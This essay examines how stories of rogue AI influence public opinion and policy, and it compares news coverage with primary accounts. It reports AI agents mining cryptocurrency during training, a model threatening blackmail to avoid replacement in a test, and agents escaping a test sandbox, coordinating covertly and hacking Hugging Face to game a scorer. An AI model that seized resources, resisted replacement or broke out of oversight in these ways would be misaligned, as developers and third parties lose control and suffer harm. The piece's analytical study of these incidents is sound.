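# Stories of Rogue AI and Their Influence on Public Opinion and AI Policy

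## What the stories contain and how one could change policy

Stories of rogue AI are films, novels, forecasts and news reports about an AI system that acts in ways its operators did not intend or authorise. Some people who want stricter control of AI hope that a vivid story or event will move governments to act. Others object that such stories draw attention to the wrong dangers. Both camps assume that the stories affect policy, and that assumption needs checking before anyone can say whether the effect is good.

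The stories differ more in setting than in plot. Usually, a system escapes its operators' control, gets money or computing power, obtains secrets, and then seizes networks or weapons. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and its 2025 sequel, an AI called the Entity, originally a cyber weapon, tricks a submarine crew into sinking their own vessel, disappears into the world's computer networks, and then takes over the nuclear arsenals. Some films leave out steps. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), there is no escape because the American government voluntarily gives a computer control of its missiles.

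Screenwriters usually give the machine a motive, such as contempt for humans or a conviction that it knows best. Researchers who take the danger seriously tend to describe a system that causes harm as a by-product of pursuing some goal. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, the interviewer brings up a robot uprising, and the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili answers that loss of control in 2026 "isn't about robots". People who have learned from films to look for malice may not recognise the danger when a system causes harm without it.

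### Fiction, forecast and report

Three kinds of story share this plot, and they license very different conclusions.

Films and novels are invented, so the fact that an event happens in one is not evidence that it is likely. A story can still make a possibility easier to picture, and it may happen to get a technical detail right.

A scenario offered as a forecast is also a story about things that have not happened, often with dates and named institutions, but its writers ask readers to believe it or at least give it some probability. What a reader may infer from it depends on its assumptions about how fast the technology improves, what companies do, and how governments respond. Vivid detail can mislead readers because each added detail makes the story easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as told.

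News reports describe events that somebody says happened, and a reader can in principle check them against a company's own account or a technical paper. What a report shows depends on whether it describes a test or an incident. Developers often try out a model in a test environment, a closed-off computer system separate from real use, and they may design the situation to tempt the model into misbehaving. A bad result then shows what the model can do under those conditions, but not how often it would do the same in real use. An incident in the outside world shows that real safeguards failed at least once, though again not how often they fail. An event can also be both a test and an incident. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

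People also mix up these kinds of story when they remember them. Only the report on the test contains any evidence about a real system, but somebody who has watched the film, read the scenario and then seen the headline may feel that three sources agree, even though the scenario's writers have probably seen the film too and the journalist may have used it to explain the test.

### The links between a story and a measure

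For a story to improve policy by way of the public, six things have to happen.

1. Exposure: people see, read or hear the story.
2. Belief or fear: they change their minds about what AI systems do or could do, or they worry more.
3. Importance: they rank the issue higher against others, such as prices or health care.
4. Official attention: ministers, legislators or regulators spend time on it.
5. A measure: a government adopts a law, an order, a rule or a budget.
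6. Fit: the measure deals with the problem that actually exists.

Suppose a television programme reports that an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own using software tools) at a shipping company copied the payroll passwords and rented extra servers with the company's money. Ten million people watch. Polls the next week find that more people believe AI agents might steal, but the public's answers about the country's most important problem do not change, so the chain breaks at the third link. A legislator whose district includes the shipping company still holds a hearing, which leads to a law requiring every AI product to have an emergency off switch. But the law does not fit the incident. The agent got the passwords because an employee had given it an administrator's account, and nobody noticed for nine days, so nobody would have pressed the switch.

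The example also shows that some links can be skipped. Presidents watch films themselves, so a story can reach them without involving the public. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in 1983, and *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Joe Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning* before signing his order on AI.

People hear stories of rogue AI alongside a great deal of other talk about AI. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, dating from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so over time. When risks came up at all, they were mostly risks of wrong information. Health is a hopeful subject, and coverage of computer security may well be gloomier, but the result is a reason not to assume that the public hears mainly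 about disaster. Frightening fiction also need not make people fearful. In surveys, people who watch more science fiction are often more favourable to new technologies, including AI, though the viewing may not have caused the attitude.

Research on agenda-setting studies the step from belief to importance, or how an issue gets the attention of the public or of officials. In the founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on and compared the answers with the news those voters could have seen. The correlation between the prominence of issues in the news and their importance to voters was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw cited Bernard Cohen's earlier remark that the press often fails to tell people what to think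 but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". They acknowledged that their correlations did not prove that the news had shaped voters' priorities. Editors may have been following their readers, or both may have been following events.

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) noted that most agenda-setting studies over the previous thirty years had compared the ranking of issues in the news with their ranking in public surveys. They distinguished this public agenda-setting from policy agenda-setting, the influence of news on what governments take up. Evidence that coverage makes the public care about AI therefore does not establish that it leads legislatures to act.

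### How a frame points to a remedy

Two reports of the same incident can draw equal attention but lead to different laws because they frame it differently. A frame is the way a message presents an issue, making some causes, risks and remedies more prominent than others. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the definition that most later writers start from. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a text need not do all four.

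Entman's main illustration is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When the wording emphasised the deaths instead, saying that 400 would die, 22 per cent chose it, though the outcome was the same.

The programme about the shipping company could be about a machine that turned on its owners, which puts the cause in the machine and makes the remedy an off switch or a ban. It could instead be about a firm that gave unsupervised software an administrator's password, in which case management is the cause and the remedy is a rule about access. Every sentence could be accurate in either version, so framing is a likely way for a true story to mislead, and fact-checking alone would miss it.

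### Events that get attention, and what follows

A focusing event is a sudden, widely reported event that draws political attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely enough to include "the personal experience of a policy maker" as well as disasters. By that definition, a president watching a film might qualify. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition. *During Disaster* (2021), by DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, lists his conditions: the event is sudden and relatively rare, it causes harm, or reveals possible harm, to a particular place or community, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. No film or forecast meets these conditions, but a news report of a real breach might.

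Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. Many disasters bring only a burst of coverage. According to research that DeLeo and colleagues review, opportunities for new policy tend to follow experience of several events rather than a single one. School shootings in the United States regularly take over the political agenda but seldom change the law, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

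Part of the difference comes from which groups are prepared to push for change and which ones block it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after an event, interest groups often try to expand the issue or contain it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses the older idea of a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and which institutions handle it. While such an arrangement holds, an issue can stay on the agenda for years without much changing.

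Writers on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for an incident with limited damage that people take as a sign of worse to come. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's use in this field to a 2019 article by Paul Christiano and notes that people disagree about how much damage it requires. In the broad sense, an AI system that tries and fails to break out of its safeguards would count, while in the narrow sense only a disaster with mass deaths would. Either way, whether an incident is a warning shot depends partly on how people interpret it, because they can see one that did little damage as a sign of worse to come or as a fault that engineers have since repaired.

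A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, lists what a warning shot would need to bring about action. It must come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people, make a strong impression, be visibly the work of AI, and turn people against further AI development. A workable policy must also be available. The post compares two cyberattacks, neither involving AI agents. An attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and is little remembered outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's control systems, but it led to petrol queues and panic buying, and the White House intervened.

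Decades of killer-robot films might make footage of an armed robot in a city street more shocking, because viewers would recognise it. Films about cyberattacks might make a real one less surprising, because viewers have already seen one on screen. Both effects are conjectures. One of the post's conditions also assumes its conclusion. The post favours a halt to the development of more capable general AI, so by that condition an event that led governments to strengthen their computer defences instead would be a failure, though on other views of the problem it would be a success.

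### Four tests of whether a story helps

Whether a story "helps" or "distorts" thus depends partly on what one already wanted. Four narrower questions are easier to answer.

One test of a story's influence is whether it makes people's beliefs more accurate. A story that increases fear can pass this test if people had underestimated the risk. But the test needs a standard of accuracy. A news report can be checked against the original record of what the system did, while a belief about the next ten years can only be compared with expert opinion, which is divided.

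Crowding out is the claim that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. It is plausible because a committee has only so many days for hearings. Entman's point that every frame leads attention away from something is about what a single text leaves out, so it doesn't establish crowding out across a whole debate. Alarm about rogue AI could just as well make people more attentive to AI in general, including fraud and discrimination. To establish crowding out, a researcher has to show that attention to the other harm fell, or would have risen without the rogue AI story.

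A new law is weak evidence that the remedy fits the failure that prompted it. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra money to existing programmes. Dramatic incidents also tend to lead to rules about dramatic incidents. For example, a duty to report serious accidents may do nothing about harm that builds up slowly across millions of users, such as psychological harm from chatbots, because there is no single incident to report.

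In 1972 Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, then loses interest as the costs of solving it become clear. Repetition may not keep people interested. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 article, uses the COVID-19 pandemic to discuss how focusing events fare amid abundant information, misinformation and political polarisation. Campaigners must also choose when to raise the alarm, and *The AI Safety community*, another forum post, weighs the risk of "crying wolf" over every minor incident against the risk of waiting too long for a major one. But a law or agency can outlast the interest that produced it, so a short burst of attention at the right moment may be enough.

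### What each kind of evidence can reach

No single method traces a story's influence from the screen to a well-fitting law. One method is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different texts or images and compare their answers. Another is the field experiment, in which they run a randomised test on people in their ordinary work or life, for example by sending different messages to legislators' offices.

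| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| News reports checked against their sources | Whether the story people received was accurate | Whether they believed it |
| Case histories of leaders | A plausible path from a film or scenario to a decision | What the leader would have done otherwise |
| Survey experiments | Whether a story changes beliefs, fear or stated priorities | Whether the change lasts or affects behaviour |
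| Field experiments | Whether campaign messages or stories get a response from officials | Whether the response becomes a measure |
| Opinion polls | How belief and importance move around an event | What moved them |
| Records of government action | Which measures followed, when, and whether they fit | Whether they would have come anyway |

The combined effect of several links is also smaller than the effect at any one of them. Suppose a quarter of adults see a film, a fifth of those viewers change their beliefs about AI, and a fifth of that group then rank the issue higher than before. Each figure would be a respectable experimental result, but together they mean that the film leads one adult in a hundred to rank the issue higher, a shift too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

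## News stories of rogue AI compared with what happened

Most well-known news stories about rogue AI are based on a first-hand account from the people who ran the system. That account usually comes from the company whose system misbehaved, so it needs checking too. In 2026, some reporters exaggerated what companies had published, and OpenAI's first statement about its own incident left out important facts.

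### Money: Alibaba's ROME agent

In December 2025 a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba released *Let It Flow*, a technical paper about an AI agent called ROME. Most of the paper explains how the team trained the agent to write software and carry out other long tasks. The story that made ROME famous takes up a few paragraphs in a passage on safety data.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and when the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the AI agent they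 were training was running code. The agent had diverted some of the processors meant for its training to mining. In one case it had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The prompts had not asked for the mining or the connection, and the agent did not need them to complete its task.

The researchers did not say how much money, if any, the agent made or where it went. They quoted none of the agent's reasoning, so their account contains no evidence of a motive. They called the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results.

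The paper had been public for about two months when a social media post set off a wave of coverage in March 2026. In Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the reporter called the paper new and the mining a "side hustle". The body of the article was mostly right. The reporter placed the episode in training, noted that the agent had not been prompted to mine, and mentioned the security alarms. The headline added that the agent had escaped and acted in secret. "Secretly" has some basis, since the researchers had written of the agent "quietly diverting compute". "Freed itself" has less basis, because the agent's actions crossed the boundary of its test environment but the researchers did not report that the model itself moved elsewhere.

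Other outlets gave the agent a personality or a motive. Tom's Hardware's headline, *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, portrays the agent as cunning, and The Block's, *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), portrays it as a hijacker, though The Block's reporter mentioned that the team had first mistaken the activity for an ordinary breach. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* went furthest, saying that ROME had apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Nothing in the researchers' account supports that claim, and their remark that the task did not require the mining counts against it.

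Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* is partly accurate. The reporter, Roland Moore-Colyer, gave the paper's correct date and told readers that ROME had not chosen to mine by "conscious decision-making". But Moore-Colyer also wrote of the agent's "newfound freedom" and stated that nobody had seen the behaviour in the training stage, although it happened during training. The error probably comes from the researchers' explanation that their first warning came from the firewall and not from their training curves. Moore-Colyer then described the mining as a route to a high score, which is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not report that mining earned the agent any reward.

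Some news stories understated the episode. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), ROME "attempted to start mining", alarms went off, and it "was stopped". The researchers had reported that ROME did divert computing power and that the alarms recurred over several runs before they understood the cause.

Errors can also pass from the press into reference works. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, which it compiles from news coverage with the help of AI. Its entry *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) summarizes the event accurately, but the AI-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident cites an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. Axios had briefly mentioned a similar lawsuit in a paragraph about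 other worries over AI, and the monitor's software seems to have treated an aside of this kind as part of the event. Incident counts from such a database therefore depend partly on what background material journalists include in their articles.

TechRound, a business site, relayed *Forbes*'s clarification that the mining ran on Alibaba's own machines, so it was not theft from an outsider, and that the agent did not "decide" to mine in a human sense. Both points are fair, but they don't address the awkward part of the paper. The team training the agent did not know what the agent was doing until a firewall raised the alarm, and then looked for a human culprit. The team's own account is also the only source for the story. Axios reported that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered its questions.

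### Secrets: a blackmail test, a classified network and a human leak

The best-known story about AI and secrets comes from a test that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described in a May 2025 safety report on its new model Claude Opus 4. Testers made the model an assistant at an invented company and gave it invented emails. From these it could learn that the company was about to replace it with another model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the other model as sharing Claude's values, Claude threatened in 84 per cent of runs to reveal the affair if it was replaced.

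Anthropic's testers had designed the scenario so that the model had little choice but to threaten the engineer or accept replacement. They found that when it had more options, it tended to send pleading emails to the people in charge. A month later, Anthropic published a follow-up with 16 models from several developers, and many of the models also made threats in a similar fictional company. The researchers said they knew of no such case in real use.

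By March 2026, reporters were citing the test as background in other stories. Semafor's report on ROME mentioned earlier research showing AIs "trying to blackmail users when faced with shutdown", though the test involved characters in emails rather than users. Axios, also writing about ROME, said Anthropic's researchers had found that their model could hide its intentions and act "to keep itself alive". Neither reporter mentioned that the company in the test was invented. Many readers will have learned of the result from brief mentions like these, which leave little room for experimental conditions.

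The figure of 84 per cent also describes a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Such scores call for caution, because a model trained directly on cases like those in the test did better on the test but not in separate audits. As of late 2026, the blackmail result is out of date as a description of current models, but it remains good evidence of what a leading model would do in 2025 when testers cornered it.

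In June 2026 the Associated Press reported that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had found weaknesses in classified US government systems. It found them in an authorised exercise, doing work that organisations commonly ask skilled people to do when they want to find and close holes in their own networks. In retellings, Mythos "broke into" nearly all of the government's classified systems.

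The two versions differ on permission, since a network's owner does not agree to a break-in. They also differ on what the model did, because finding a weakness comes before using it to get in. In both versions the model did what its operators wanted, so this was not a case of rogue AI. The accurate version is still alarming for a government. If a model can find these weaknesses for a network's owners, a similar model could find them for someone else, and classified networks are among the systems that states protect most carefully.

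A third story concerned a person's use of AI, not misbehaviour by a machine. In January 2026 *Politico* reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US cyber agency CISA, had uploaded sensitive government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were marked for official use only but were not classified. Automated security warnings flagged the uploads, and officials reviewed whether they had caused harm. Gottumukkala had obtained special permission to use ChatGPT at a time when the department blocked it for most staff.

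This case is included because it is easily mistaken for one of rogue AI. It involved an AI system, government secrets and a leak, as in the film plot, but a person made every decision. Rules for dealing with it would cover what officials may paste into commercial software, since work on controlling AI agents would not have prevented the leak.

### Infrastructure: the Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents given one often looked for ways to cheat. They used flaws in OpenAI's internal software to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. Between 10 and 13 July, hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, took full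 control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The facts came out in stages.

- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. As the software developer Simon Willison noted in a guide to the first documents, the company did not yet know which model was responsible.
- On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it during an internal test.
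- In late July Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, and OpenAI added two updates to its first post.
- On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, published an independent analysis.

OpenAI's post of 21 July named the test and said that the models were running with reduced "cyber refusals", meaning that they were less likely than usual to decline hacking tasks. The post did not call the models rogue. Yet the Associated Press story published as ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) attributed the word to OpenAI, as did a BBC headline quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*: "OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack". OpenAI did use the word "unprecedented". Among the headlines collected in Straight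 Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, CNBC's was more accurate. It said that the models "broke out of training environment to hack Hugging Face", though the environment was for evaluation, not training.

The reporting below the headlines was often good. The Associated Press opened by comparing the event to science fiction, but then mentioned the test and the reduced guardrails. It also quoted a computer scientist, John Thickstun, who thought the disclosure suited a company that needed to raise money. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported on the day of the disclosure that OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on purpose. Its headline has a small error, since OpenAI had described a combination of models, not just one.

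Early impressions of which models were involved were misleading. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable, unnamed model were involved. Astral Codex Ten passed on a rumour that the unnamed model was GPT-6, but on 28 July OpenAI described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. In a summary of the independent analysis, Redwood's chief scientist put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5 per cent (Greenblatt, 2026), so most of the activity came from the prototype.

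#### What the agents were after

In July OpenAI explained the attack as an attempt to get the test answers from Hugging Face's database, and most journalists reported this explanation accurately. But according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers within hours. They had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answers. They attacked mainly to find out how this scorer worked so that they could fool it.

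The agents were wrong about the scorer: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary of its technical report, explains that the company's own version of the test did not check how an agent had reached an answer. The agents broke into another company "for no improvement on evaluation score". OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 exercises before the incident, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the agents' message board. "Cheating on a test" is therefore an accurate short description. It conveys how narrow the aim was, but it may also make the event sound less harmful than it was to the company the agents broke into.

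A more consequential mistake was a reassuring one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. The evidence at the time was Hugging Face's record of the agents' actions, which did not include their reasoning. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run every potentially destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. OpenAI also had the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts, and published extracts in August. One agent had written that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others called it unethical and refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognised the activity as out of scope and joined anyway, mostly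 because they expected it to help the group's cheating. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

A model's written reasoning does not always show what caused its behaviour, but it is far better evidence than anyone has for ROME. In this case, it supports a more worrying account than the one Forlini gave in July.

#### How many agents

Public accounts repeated the figures less faithfully than the story. Wijk and colleagues counted the agents from data that OpenAI gave them. METR's president, Chris Painter, presented the figures at a Senate hearing on 30 September. His written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), opens with a plea for "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*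 (Liu, 2026) reported what he told the senators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, gave a rounder number at the same hearing, in remarks published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). A month earlier, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) had used a vaguer one.

| | Wijk and colleagues | Painter, as Liu reported | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
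| Agents launched in the test | tens of thousands | about 10,000 | |
| Agents on the message board | roughly 1,200 | roughly 1,200 | "thousands" (Axios) |
| Messages and files exchanged | over 70,000 | over 70,000 | |
| Agents in the attack | roughly 700 | approximately 700 | "about a thousand strong" (Kokotajlo) |

None of these differences changes what a legislator ought to do. The gap in the first row may come from counting different sets of runs, and Kokotajlo may have had the message board in mind. But the differences do show that a number can grow by almost half between a published analysis and a Senate hearing five weeks later, even when a specialist is speaking. Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the attackers also needs context, because most of those actions failed, as Forlini reported.

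#### What the first official account left out

In its July post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August timeline shows that an alert led staff to investigate on 19 July, and that they connected the activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. The agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May. One OpenAI team saw an agent doing this in late May, along with forbidden internet access, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had gone on to gain administrator access to one of its own research clusters by 19 July. A news story that faithfully repeated the July post would therefore have been incomplete.

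The independent analysis fills only some of the gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. This excluded the earlier signs, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of its safeguards. The investigators took no payment, and they reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions without their noting the removal. However, OpenAI is still the main source on what it knew in May and June.

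Reporters and companies corrected some errors. In late July Reuters reported that the agents had also got into the systems of Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face then amended its own report to clarify that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised. One of Modal's customers had left an application open to the internet, and the agents had used it as a base. Other stories from the same weeks are easy to confuse with this one. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, relayed a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. CNAS added that any link to the Hugging Face attack was unclear.

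### A false story: the Air Force drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone's AI earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator to approve each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator in the simulation because the operator's refusals kept it from earning points. After it was taught not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

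The society printed these remarks in a summary of the conference on its website, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here. They drew little attention for several days. Around 1 June people began sharing the passage on social media, and news sites turned it into headlines. The technology site Motherboard reported that a drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test. Nobody had died even in this version, but a reader who missed the word "simulated" could easily have thought someone had.

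An Air Force spokesperson soon told the news site *Insider* that the service had run no such simulation. On 2 June the society added a statement from Hamilton, who said he had "misspoken" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never carried out. Motherboard rewrote its headline.

Unlike with the ROME stories, checking the source document would not have caught this error, because the document was itself mistaken. The headline matched the society's summary, which quoted a senior officer who had said "we were training it". Journalists needed a second source, such as the Air Force's press office or a record of the simulation, and the first wave of articles went out without one.

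Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and it reflects a real problem that researchers call reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI's August post gives the example of an old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. The Hugging Face agents were also pursuing a score, and they broke rules to get it. Their behavior makes the thought experiment look more sensible than it did in 2023, but the drone incident did not happen and so is not a precedent.

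### The errors that recur

The most common fault in these stories is leaving out the conditions of a test, which often determine how likely the behaviour is. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. Someone who read only that "OpenAI's AI" had attacked a company might reasonably have worried about the chatbot on their phone, but they would have greatly overestimated the risk.

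The lowered safeguards are less reassuring than people who stress them sometimes assume. OpenAI had made its models more willing to attack software inside the exercise, but it had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. Developers will also keep having reason to test dangerous abilities with some protections off, because otherwise they would be measuring the protections. The same conditions are therefore likely to return with stronger models.

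The motives that news stories attribute to AI agents are harder to judge. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, objects similarly to "swarm" and thinks the explanation behind it is "relatively mundane". The complaint is right for ROME, because there is no record of the agent's reasoning and journalists invented any motive they gave it. It is only partly right for the Hugging Face agents, because the press did not make up the word "swarm" but took it from the agents' messages about themselves.

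Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, wrote that the agents "conspired". They did coordinate and try to alter records of what they had done, but as far as their reasoning shows, they were hiding from the automated scorer. Greenblatt reported that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. "Conspired" is therefore accurate about their behaviour but misleading about its target, since reading it as a plot against people goes beyond the evidence.

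Retellings of the Mythos story wrongly present an authorised test as an attack when they say that Mythos broke into the government's networks. Calling the Hugging Face breach "only a test" would be the opposite mistake and just as inaccurate, because the test OpenAI had authorised turned into an attack that Hugging Face had not. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the columnist Casey Newton complained that few people seemed ready to face what the breach implied.

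The seriousness of the facts varies from case to case. The drone story had no facts behind it. The blackmail result was a finding about one generation of models under pressure, and the CISA upload was an ordinary lapse by an official with an unusual job. ROME's mining did limited damage, but its developers were slow to understand it, which is a better reason for concern than anything in the headlines. The facts of the Hugging Face case fully justify the alarm, though not every word used to express it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes it as the first known case in which an AI system acting against its developer's intentions picked a target and carried out an attack from start to finish. By August OpenAI itself was calling the breach a "warning shot" and writing of possible "loss-of-control incidents", language close to that of the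 July headlines.

The accurate version also suggests a more specific remedy than "rogue AI" does, which is to monitor agents during tests. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In July, OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs in a similar way, but not these tests.

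## Films and a scenario that reached national leaders

Three stories about machines out of control are known to have reached the top of the American government. Reagan watched *WarGames* in 1983 and Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* in 2023, and journalists have credited both films with changing policy. Vice President J. D. Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario published as a forecast in 2025.

We cannot observe what would have happened in 1983 without the film, so any case for its influence has to come from the historical record. Political scientists call this kind of investigation process tracing. Timing can rule out a film's influence on decisions made before its release, but timing alone cannot show that it influenced later ones. A memo from the time in which an official gave the film as a reason for acting would be much stronger evidence, because few other explanations would account for it.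 Witnesses can report what people said in meetings, but they often do so decades later, after the story has been embellished in retelling. The hardest thing to establish is what was already under way. A film's influence is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and popular accounts tend to leave out that comparison.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

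In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for a games company has his computer dial one telephone number after another. He instead reaches a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The military has recently given this computer control of its missiles because too many officers refused to turn their launch keys in a drill. The computer keeps playing and tries to launch the real missiles.

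*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties. Shortly before the release, he happened to see Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway, signalled that he would call her, and arranged the screening through her office. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, attended the screening and remembers that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen.

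Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next. On 8 June Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*. Nobody had, so he told them the plot, while some of the legislators suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey replied a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

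Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham could answer quickly because he knew the NSA had long been getting into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and he expected others could do the same to the United States. According to Kaplan, Reagan's question led to 15 months of memos and studies, which ended on 17 September 1984 when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

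The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), covered computers as well as telephone and radio links. It required government systems that handled classified information to be secure, and other sensitive government systems to be protected in proportion to the threat. It made the director of the NSA "National Manager", with authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and set minimum standards. The government was to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, help private companies. Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including business and personal ones. This goes well beyond the text, although opponents at the time feared something similar.

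### Whether officials already had the proposal

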